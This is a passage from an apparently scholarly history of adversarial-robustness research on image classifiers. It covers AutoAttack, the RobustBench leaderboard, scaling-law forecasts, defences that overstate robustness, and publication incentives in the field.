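In September 2021, the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* turned these findings into advice. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) wrote that most research on adversarial robustness concerned l_p perturbations, and that although simplified problems help to drive progress, researchers might avoid "focusing too heavily on any one particular simplification". Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the agenda's four authors, had also worked on the study of unforeseen attacks.

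They recommended studying attacks that people can see and attacks whose form the defender doesn't know beforehand. Like Gilmer and colleagues before them, they used malware and copyright filters as examples.

Hendrycks and colleagues also questioned the assumptions about the defender. A self-driving car has several cameras, and an image altered to fool one of them may not match what the others record. A system might change while in use, whereas most published defences stay fixed. If outsiders can only query a model, it may be practical to defend it against attackers who have few queries or none. The agenda still listed better adversarial training and better certificates among its research directions.

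Testing against unforeseen attacks has its own weaknesses as a proxy. Once a benchmark's attacks are public, designers can tune their defences to them, so the attacks are no longer unforeseen. Kang and colleagues asked researchers not to train on their six attacks, but nothing enforces this. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, adds that Kaufmann and colleagues proposed eighteen attacks but evaluated with only eight, at three strengths, to keep the evaluation manageable. It also notes that there is little theory to predict when robustness will carry over to a new attack, and that a training penalty known to improve this carry-over lowers accuracy on unattacked images.

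Later work has made some progress on the average case. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 21 attacks on CIFAR-10. Its experiments started with a network already robust to l_infinity noise, trained it for three more rounds against one attack at a time, and measured the effect on its robustness to the others. Training on l_p attacks improved robustness to most of the attacks outside the l_p family, while training on most of those attacks reduced l_p robustness. This is a reason to choose an l_p attack if a defender can train against only one kind. It is also the strongest recent evidence that the standard problem was not an arbitrary place to start.

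Another approach is to update a model as new attacks appear, instead of trying to prepare it for all of them in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies how to do this, assuming that defenders will learn of new attacks after the model is in use. Spam filters and antivirus products have long relied on updates too. This approach leaves the system exposed to a new attack until someone notices it.

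*AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports results for defences that clean an image before classifying it. The models were tuned only on l_infinity attacks, and the best of them kept 70.18% accuracy under l_2 attacks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. That is a good result for an attack type the model had not trained on, but l_2 noise is much more similar to l_infinity noise than snow or warping is. Defences that clean images have also been hard to evaluate. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, notes that the usual software computes wrong gradients through diffusion-based cleaning models, so high figures for such defences may partly reflect weak attacks.

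The same review ranks worst-case robustness to multiple attacks first among five open research gaps, and still relies on the 2023 results of Dai and colleagues to describe it. In September 2026, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* described the gains from training on several threats, new loss functions, larger models and ensembles as still limited, and said the last two required too much computation for practical use.

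## 2020–2026: AutoAttack, the RobustBench leaderboard and what its gains consist of

In 2020, while other researchers were trying to widen the standard problem, two released AutoAttack, a fixed package of attacks for properly measuring robustness on its narrow form. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that uses AutoAttack, followed the same year. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the highest robust accuracy in the ranking has risen from 44.04%, for the network of Mądry and colleagues, to 73.71%. Better training methods account for part of the rise, and much of the rest comes from larger networks and hundreds of millions of computer-generated training images.

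### Four attacks with no settings to adjust

Bad evaluations continued after the 2019 checklist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow it could go wrong, because they had to adjust each attack's settings for every new defence. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to be run unchanged on every defence, so that the result would not depend on who ran it. It combines four attacks, two of which are improved versions of projected gradient descent.

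Projected gradient descent normally takes steps of one fixed size. Large steps keep jumping over the best perturbation, while small ones may never get near it. Auto-PGD, the improved version, starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball. In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, then at shorter and shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

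AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with the usual loss and once with a new one. The usual loss has the weakness that defensive distillation had brought to light: when a network's logits are very large, the gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein therefore divided the gap between logits by another gap:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first belongs to the correct label, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged at −200/400, so inflated logits no longer flatten the gradient. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network under Auto-PGD was 89.48% with the usual loss and 0% with a version of the new loss that targets each wrong label in turn.

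The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes, treating the boundary as flat near the current image. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches, keeps those that bring the network closer to misclassifying the image, and sends the network up to 5,000 versions of each image. The attacks run one after another, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

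Used alone, each attack would have overestimated the robust accuracy of some networks. Compared with the best of the four, Auto-PGD with the usual loss was off by up to 89 percentage points, Square Attack by 70, FAB by 59, and Auto-PGD with the new loss by 12. Square Attack was especially useful on MNIST, where it lowered the published figure for all nine networks. This fits Tramèr and Boneh's finding that MNIST networks can learn gradient masking from adversarial training.

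Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the other network, it was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation. Croce and Hein also tested six networks that use randomness, three of them at two perturbation budgets, and all nine results were lower than reported. Several networks that had been reported as more robust than the one by Mądry and colleagues turned out to be less robust. One fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, while the network by Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

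Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence.

### Entry rules and a second column

Before 2020, researchers usually tested their own defences with attacks they chose themselves. Contests in 2017 and 2018 compared defences directly, but each ended at a deadline. The website RobustML listed defences and relied on other researchers to attack them, which few did. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a ranking that stays open to new entries and begins with the same test, AutoAttack, for each one. Designers normally have to supply the trained network, and the RobustBench team runs AutoAttack on it independently.

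RobustBench accepts a classifier only if its gradients are generally not zero, it always gives the same answer for the same image, and it does not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. These rules exclude defences such as thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN, all of which Athalye and colleagues had attacked in 2018. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs mostly obstruct gradient attacks without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works reliably on them. They concede that the rules may bias the ranking, since randomness, for instance, can be useful, and randomized smoothing depends on it. The top-ranked defence is therefore the best of those that a fixed suite of attacks can measure, and an excluded defence might be better.

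Some misleading defences satisfy the rules, so AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. A black-box attack that outdoes white-box ones is a familiar symptom of gradient masking. The warning grew out of one case, a network with the k-Winners-Take-All defence. Its designers had reported 52.4%. FAB found no adversarial examples for it at all, and the full AutoAttack left 18.50%, mainly because of Square Attack. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, accuracy fell to 7.40%. (Tramèr and colleagues' figure of 0.16% is for a different network with the same defence.)

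RobustBench also has two columns for robust accuracy. One gives the AutoAttack result, and the other, headed "best known", gives the lowest figure anyone has reported for that network within the same perturbation budget, including with adaptive attacks. The leaderboard ranks networks by the best-known figure.

### The record since 2018

The table lists successive records from the April 2026 copy of RobustBench. A WideResNet is a common kind of image network; the first number in its name refers to its depth and the second to its width.

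| Year | Network | Extra training images | Ordinary accuracy | Best-known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
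| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network in the last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). It was still first in April 2026, perhaps partly because it lacked challengers. In July, Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) noted that the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024. In September, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described AutoAttack as the standard tool.

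### Training methods, size, data and computation

A WideResNet trained without adversarial training has a robust accuracy of 0.0% on RobustBench, so adversarial training by itself brought the first 44 percentage points. Every record since has used some form of it. Many entries share a network design or a dataset, so comparing them can roughly separate the sources of the later gains.

Comparing only WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without extra images shows the effect of training methods. The best result among these rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 53.08% in 2019 and 58.04% in 2022, and no later such entry has beaten that. So 14 of the roughly 30 points gained since 2018 could be gained without a larger network or more data, and most of those 14 came within about a year.

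Network size has a clear effect of its own. One 2021 paper trained three networks with the same 100 million generated images. The smallest, a ResNet-18, reached 58.50% robust accuracy, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and the largest, a WideResNet-70-16, reached 66.10%.

Extra photographs helped about as much. In a 2020 paper, a WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% without them and 65.87% with them. Suitable photographs are scarce, however, and later record-setting networks were trained on generated images instead. The quality of the image generator seems to matter more than the number of images. A WideResNet-28-10 from 2023, trained with 20 million images from a better generator, scored 67.31%, almost four points more than the 2021 network of the same design trained with 100 million. The two papers also differed in other ways, so the better generator may not explain the whole gain.

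These contributions don't simply add up, since a large network gains little if it has too few images to learn from. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how the factors interact. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using generators of several qualities, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

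N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the experiments. E is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited data. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real CIFAR-10 images.

Computation is proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger network means fewer images. By this formula, it is best to increase both at nearly the same rate. With ten times the computation, each should be about three times as large.

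The 70.69% network from 2023 had been too large for its training data. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, used more images, and reached 71.59%. The other two percentage points of their record came with more computation. With the usual ten-step attack, each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

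One of their networks trained only on generated images and still reached 71.7%. Researchers judge the generators by how closely their images resemble CIFAR-10, so the recent gains come partly from training on more and more images like those in CIFAR-10. Anyone with a different task would need an equally good generator for that task. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same small size but 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

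### Defences that fit the suite

MeanSparse would hold the record, at 75.28%, if entries were ranked by the AutoAttack column alone. It is an operation that designers can add to a trained network to suppress small variations of the network's internal signals around their averages. Most of the robustness comes from other researchers' networks, so the useful comparison is between the same network with and without MeanSparse. The figures below come from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pages of RobustBench.

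| Addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the 71.07% network from 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on a CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural-ODE layer on the 2021 record network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

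The adapted attack on MeanSparse combined Auto-PGD with backward pass differentiable approximation, a technique that Athalye and colleagues had introduced six years before MeanSparse appeared. The neural-ODE defence adds a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The evaluators tested this defence with AutoAttack and with adversarial examples made for the original network, and its robust accuracy fell by seven points.

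In all four cases, the addition appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack but slightly reduce it under the adapted attack. These results give no evidence that the additions helped. They don't prove that the additions did harm either, because both figures are upper bounds.

AutoAttack does not appear to have flagged MeanSparse. It issues a warning when the gradient-free Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks, so a defence that hinders both kinds of attack about equally will not trigger it.

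Such failures are rare across the leaderboard. Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks, only four have a lowest reported robust accuracy more than one point below their AutoAttack result: the two that use MeanSparse, the neural-ODE network and k-Winners-Take-All. For plain adversarially trained networks, adding a strong attack called MultiTargeted usually lowers robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points. However, many entries have probably never been tested with an attack designed for them, and their two figures are equal only because nobody has reported a lower one.

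The failures are much more common near the top of the leaderboard. If the ranking followed AutoAttack, the two MeanSparse networks and the neural-ODE network would hold three of the first five places. Selection would produce this pattern even if no designer set out to exploit AutoAttack, because when people try many ideas and the highest score wins, the winners will include ideas that AutoAttack happens to overrate. A test can therefore be accurate for most entries but unreliable for those with the highest scores.

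The correction is easy to overlook. In 2026, Bunzel used the AutoAttack column and named MeanSparse the most robust model on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, although RobustBench had already listed the lower figure.

### Would new test images reveal the problem?

Researchers have tested classifiers on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for many years, so they may also have fitted their designs to those particular images. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested for this by running existing classifiers on new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which they collected by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell noticeably, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. This suggests that the newer classifiers' lead did not come from fitting the old test images.

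That study measured ordinary accuracy. Croce and colleagues also measured robust accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images, and found that networks with higher robust accuracy on the old images generally had higher robust accuracy on the new ones. Robustness gains therefore do not seem to depend much on the particular test images, although the correlation does not rule out a general drop in robust accuracy on the new images.

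To expose a defence like MeanSparse, evaluators have to change the attack while keeping the budget. Testing on new photographs won't do this, because an attack that fails for a reason built into the network will fail on those too. To find out whether robustness depends on the budget itself, evaluators have to allow other changes to the images, such as rotations or snow. The networks in the previous section did badly on many of these. A defence can pass any one of these three checks and fail the other two.

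### A plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also used their formula to predict that robust accuracy under the present approach will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to this would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Their record network took somewhat over 10²¹ operations, so the gap is a factor of nearly a billion.

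The forecast extends a curve far beyond the data behind it, and the experiments covered only one family of networks, one dataset and one method of adversarial training. Three versions of the formula gave similar results, which suggests that its exact form matters little, but a better training method could change all the constants. Improvements in training method produced the 14-point rise for the WideResNet-34-10. The estimate is good evidence that more computation alone won't solve the problem, but weaker evidence that 90% is a limit for any method.

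### Images that no longer fit their labels

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled the attacked versions and marked each answer as confident or not. The three people then labelled the originals.

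The researchers accepted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one did so confidently. 727 of the images were invalid by this rule. In 39% of these, the network and most of the judges chose the same wrong label. The attack had, for example, turned a horse into something that the judges also took for another animal, and the benchmark counted the network's answer as an error.

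The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on the 2,629 attacked images. If they had labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this figure. The stricter count of 727 is 7.3% of the test set. Some of the remaining errors are unrelated to the attack, since the people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, which are only 32 pixels wide.

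Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid images from the benchmark. Without them, their network scores 79.49% and humans score 96.46%. But the network misclassified all 727 of the invalid images, so removing them was bound to raise its score. An attack on another network would make different images invalid, so a fair comparison would require checking the images separately for each network.

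The study also left out the 7,371 images that the network labelled correctly. The perturbations may have changed what some of these images show too, in which case the network was wrong to keep its answer. Tramèr and colleagues had found many such cases on MNIST in 2020, using much larger perturbations. If they also occur on CIFAR-10, the benchmark counts some mistakes as correct, in addition to counting some correct answers as mistakes.

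Three judges from one team can give only a rough estimate, so Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images online as a quiz to collect more answers. Their result still weakens the usual justification for the budget of 8/255. RobustBench relies on limits that are supposed to leave every label unchanged. This assumption mattered little while changes nobody could see were enough to fool networks. To fool a network that resists such changes, an attack has to alter the picture more meaningfully. Guy Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that images made to fool a robust network are also more likely to fool people than images made to fool an ordinary one.

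### Arguments over a standard test

Some critics had already argued that the benchmark was too severe. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) trained a simple detector on the mixture of coarse and fine patterns in an image and in the network's inner layers. AutoAttack fooled their CIFAR-10 network every time, but the detector missed only 0.33% of the altered images, compared with 40.67% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network. They concluded that AutoAttack would almost never succeed in practice.

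They also doubted that results on small images carry over to larger ones. On ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, a detector that used only the image missed 11.00% of the adversarial images AutoAttack generated, compared with 4.33% at 64 × 64. They warned that a benchmark this strong might hold back methods that would be useful in practice.

The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. None of the attacks took the detector into account, and detecting such attacks is weak evidence, since Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2017 that adapted attacks could get past ten detectors. The network was also not adversarially trained, unlike most networks in the ranking. AutoAttack uses the perturbation budget freely because it is designed to find any adversarial example within that budget, not the faintest one. Lorenz and colleagues had a stronger case for questioning the size of the budget,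 as the invalid images later confirmed.

A severe test also can't distinguish between models that all fail it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on many qualities, used weaker attacks because AutoAttack reduced nearly all the models without robust training to below 10% accuracy.

By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, yet Croce and colleagues wrote that it was often unclear which defences worked. Problems like this are the main argument for a standard test. When defences were tested in the same way, several apparent advances proved less robust than earlier defences, and the best results came from variants of one method with more data and better training. Attacks could overfit too, because their designers had usually tried them on the same two well-known defences, where the best attacks differed by a few hundredths of a percentage point.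 RobustBench gave designers more than 80 networks to test on.

Adaptive attacks are still necessary under standardised evaluation, and its designers never claimed otherwise. MeanSparse lost its lead because someone supplied a better attack and RobustBench had a place to record it. The automatic test works well as a first filter, but a new record should be tested with an adaptive attack before anyone relies on it.

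### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robustness papers usually report a defended network's accuracy on unaltered images, but seldom the accuracy of a comparable ordinary network. Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 robust networks in four RobustBench rankings. The differences are averages in percentage points. The comparison with a similar design uses ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture.

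| Ranking | Mean ordinary accuracy of robust networks | Difference from the best ordinary network | Difference from a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity, 8/255 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 0.5 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l_infinity, 8/255 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, l_infinity, 4/255 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The best ordinary networks often use newer designs than the robust ones, so the last column is a better estimate of the loss due to robustness itself. It is still approximate, because Bunzel had to substitute a related design in about half the cases. With exact matches only, the loss is 7.92 points on the main CIFAR-10 ranking and 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

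The loss of ordinary accuracy is smaller for the most robust networks. On the main CIFAR-10 ranking, the ten most robust trail the best ordinary network by an average of 5.85 points in ordinary accuracy. Between 2018 and 2024, the record-setting networks also improved on both measures, with ordinary accuracy rising from 87.14% to 93.68% and robust accuracy from 44.04% to 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, however, the ten most robust networks are still 21.21 points behind the best ordinary network in ordinary accuracy.

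A drop of a few percentage points in accuracy can mean many more errors. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 99.50% accurate, so it misclassifies one image in 200, while the record robust network misclassifies about one in 16. The robust network is therefore an easier target for an attacker who submits unmodified images until one is misclassified.

Goodfellow's 2018 formula, which weighs ordinary errors against errors under attack, shows how much the trade-off has improved. For the two networks of Mądry and colleagues, robust training reduced total errors only if attacks made up at least 15% of inputs. For the 2024 record network, the threshold is about 7% compared with the best ordinary network and about 3% compared with an ordinary WideResNet with 96.0% accuracy. These thresholds assume that every attack on the ordinary network succeeds and that attackers limit their changes to 8/255.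 If they rotate or blur the image instead, the robust network protects less and the thresholds rise.

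## 2017–2026: Why researchers stayed with one problem, and whether the effort was wasted

Researchers kept working on the norm ball even after Gilmer and colleagues had published their objections and others had measured the threat-model gap. They did so partly because of how conferences choose papers and partly because of habits that machine learning researchers had formed decades earlier. The work was not necessarily wasted, because researchers with poor incentives can still learn a good deal.

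### How large the literature is

For years Nicholas Carlini kept an unfiltered list of papers on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018), a reading guide last updated in November 2019, said the list had more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 by September 2025, when the updates stopped, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, an average increase of about 2,200 a year. Researchers at Waseda have continued the list with a program trained on Carlini's choices. The program added 2,806 papers from the following year, 226 of them in August 2026.

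These totals count papers on far more than small changes to photographs. The entries for August 2026 include work on poisoned training data, instructions hidden in documents to mislead language models, and sheets of paper used to hijack robots. The program also includes any paper it scores at 40% or higher, so some entries are only loosely related.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, came closer to counting defences. They searched more than 600,000 papers from ten years of a public archive and picked out just over 10,000 that seemed to concern adversarial examples. A language model then selected 1,652 of these that seemed to concern defences. They had set it to include doubtful cases, so the true number is probably lower. If each paper took one researcher six months, the 1,652 papers took about 800 years of work in total.

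Researchers have re-tested only a small part of this work. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, or about 2% of the 1,652. Nobody knows how the rest would fare. Dozens of them are variants of adversarial training, which has held up well, but many others have been attacked only by their own designers.

### Why weak tests get published

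In February 2020, after helping to break thirteen more defences, Carlini tried to explain why defences kept failing. He estimated that ICLR and two other leading conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), had each received between 50 and 100 defences in their latest rounds. He was concerned about how often the best conferences accepted broken defences, not about flawed papers that reviewers rejected, and he suggested three causes.

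Evaluating defences against adversarial examples is difficult because researchers trained in machine learning are used to showing that a method works, while a security evaluation requires them to look for every way to make it fail.

Another problem was a shortage of qualified reviewers. Checking someone else's evaluation is even harder than doing one, and with so many submissions, some will go to people who have never attacked a defence. Suppose a conference receives sixty defences, and each has a 95% chance of getting at least one reviewer who can judge its attacks. On average, three submissions will get no such reviewer and will need only to look convincing to be accepted. The chance that all sixty are covered is under 5%.

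The remaining cause was that designers gain nothing by breaking their own defence. If they spend six months building it and then find an attack that defeats it, they have a negative result that no conference will accept. Carlini did not accuse anyone of deliberately running bad evaluations. But good attacks take time to develop, and researchers with limited time are unlikely to spend it on work that will leave them with nothing to publish if it succeeds.

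Outsiders have little reason to test a defence themselves. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers do not usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to look for a flaw that many defences share. This has made attack papers more instructive, but it also means that a defence with an ordinary mistake of its own can go unchallenged for a long time.

Carlini's largest complaint was that, as far as he could tell, a defence got accepted only if its designers claimed that it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. He thought nearly every such claim was wrong. He also knew of good papers that defended against a more restricted attacker and that conferences kept rejecting. A defence against someone limited to 100 queries, for example, would suit many of the companies that Grosse and colleagues later surveyed, but a reviewer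 could dismiss it because a white-box attacker would get through. Researchers who took Gilmer and colleagues' advice and began from one realistic attacker were therefore more likely to be rejected than those who made broader claims.

His account is an impression he formed from breaking many defences and reading about many more. He gave no figures on rejected papers or reviewers' experience. The re-tests partly support the first cause, since by 2020 nearly all designers attempted an adaptive attack and the attempts still failed. But half-hearted and unskilled attempts are hard to tell apart in a paper, so the re-tests can't show how much of the problem came from incentives and how much from difficulty.

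### Sixty defences and five places

Selection can do damage even if incentives don't affect any designer's effort. Imagine that sixty teams each submit a defence to a conference, and every defence has a true robust accuracy of 45%. The teams' attacks differ in strength, so their reported figures are too high by 0 to 40 points, evenly spread. The average submission reports 65%. The conference accepts the five defences with the highest figures.

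Those five report robustness between 82% and 85%, overstating it by about 39 points on average, while the other 55 overstate theirs by about 18. The team with the strongest attack correctly reports 45%, and its paper is the first to be rejected. Nobody has cheated, and the reviewers have ranked the reported figures correctly, but the accepted papers are the ones with the weakest tests.

Each of the five loses nearly half its accuracy when re-tested. The average overstatement among all sixty was only half as large, so the five do not show that the whole field is this careless. Published defences are a biased sample of those that researchers build.

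Real defences also differ in quality. Their true robustness might be spread evenly between 40% and 50%, independently of how weak their tests are. In that case, a reported figure anywhere from 50% to 80% gives no information about which defence is better, because every true value is equally likely to have produced it. The five winners would be about two points more robust than the average submission, and their tests would still overstate their robustness by about 37 points.

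A standard attack reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose everyone has to use an attack that overstates a defence's robustness by at most 10 points. The five winners are now almost four points better than average, so the conference does choose somewhat better defences. But it still favours defences whose robustness is overstated, and the winners' figures are nearly nine points too high. The top of RobustBench, where MeanSparse would have led on its AutoAttack figure, resembles this milder case.

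*The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, had described a similar process across science in 2016. In their simulation, laboratories copy the methods of those that publish most. Careful work is slow, so careless laboratories publish more and their methods spread. The share of false findings rises, although no scientist intends this. Replication slows this process but does not stop it.

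The comparison only partly fits defences. By 2020 designers routinely included adaptive attacks in their evaluations, although the pressure to publish had presumably not eased. Selection favoured weak tests, but repeated public failures and the advice that followed them pushed designers towards stronger ones.

### Benchmarks as a remedy

The preference for a single number is much older than research on adversarial examples. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces it to a funding crisis. In the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers had many theories and no agreed way to choose between them. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and speech recognition lost most of its funding.

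In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the US military research agency DARPA, proposed to fund speech recognition research again under new rules. Teams would compete to transcribe recordings they had not heard before, and whoever got the most words right would receive the grant. The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. One used rules written by experts, and the other was a statistical model that some linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, and the following year it won easily.

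Counting correct words was a crude measure because it ignored which words mattered to the meaning. But it settled a dispute that years of argument had left open, and other parts of AI, including computer vision, adopted this kind of scoring. Koch and Peterson write that a record score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main machine-learning conferences.

They think the same practice is partly responsible for narrowing the field. Using interviews, archives and estimated publication rates from 1993 to 2018, they found that work on neural networks surged in 2013, after a large network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Research on rival methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, stagnated. They argue that when a paper's importance depends on a record score, the safest career choice is to improve the current best method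 slightly.

The publication rates show that the other methods faded, but not why. Koch and Peterson themselves give several more causes: graphics processors and large datasets suited neural networks unusually well, and the companies with these resources preferred research with predictable returns.

Robustness research after 2018 looks like a small version of this history, with one record after another built on adversarial training. A cautious researcher would also have built on it. But adversarial training was also the main method that stayed robust when outsiders attacked it, so researchers might have concentrated on it even if nobody had cared about records.

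Koch and Peterson say that incentives favour small, safe improvements, while Carlini says that reviewers rejected such papers and wanted something groundbreaking. These explanations can be reconciled, despite their apparent conflict, because robustness research differed from most of machine learning. In most of the field, a new idea that beats the record is hard to find, so researchers settle for a modest improvement. In robustness research, a paper could more easily combine novelty with a high score by introducing a new mechanism that happened to mask gradients. Such a mechanism also needed far less computation than a larger adversarially trained network.

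### Studies of benchmarks in general

Several studies have examined how machine-learning researchers use benchmarks, mostly without treating robustness as a separate topic. The most systematic is by Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, who used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and the datasets they used. For each of 133 research tasks they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe inequality of income. It is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally often, and 1 if they all use the same one:

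G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average use. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. If papers used one of a task's four datasets 70 times and the others 10 times each, the corrected coefficient is 0.60.

That was also the median for the 133 tasks in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though more slowly, if at all, in language research. In most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets originally made for another task.

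Bernard Koch suggested a social reason in an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). Researchers may know of a more suitable dataset but use a famous one so that others will take their paper seriously. Datasets created by about twelve institutions accounted for at least half of all dataset use. Koch stressed that the study measured a risk. It did not test whether this concentration had distorted progress or wasted money.

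Robustness research fits the pattern of borrowing datasets. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were all built for ordinary recognition, without an attacker in mind. Apruzzese and colleagues found a preference for images in security papers on attacks and defences, which is consistent with this pattern.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Benchmark Lottery* that the choice of tasks in a benchmark partly determines which models rank highest. They compared the scores of 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a popular test of language understanding. Across the 70 possible ways to choose four of those tasks, six different models came first, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings of the top three disagreed.

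The choice of attacks has a similar effect on defences. Kang and colleagues found that the best training budget against l_infinity attacks was not the best against other attacks. If the field had ranked networks by an average over several kinds of attack, designers would have tuned them differently.

A benchmark can also rank methods consistently and still measure the wrong thing. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that researchers treat tests such as ImageNet as measures of general visual ability, although the tests consist of whatever data was convenient to collect. They call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that the test does not represent what people claim it does. They repeat computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many researchers have competed to classify irises and mushrooms in two standard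 datasets, with no visible effect on botany or mycology.

This position paper, supported by two case studies, is about claims of general ability rather than security, but its argument also applies to defences. The contests of the 1980s scored systems on a narrow task that somebody wanted done, whereas robust accuracy in the norm ball did not correspond to any such task.

Later work has mostly added detail to this picture. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* analysed about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks and found that groups spanning several institutions, and groups that persevered, were more likely to set records. Staying with a benchmark therefore seems to help groups set records, though this may not hold beyond those 25. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, discusses Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks suit methods that improve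 reliably with scale.

### Why benchmarks worked better elsewhere

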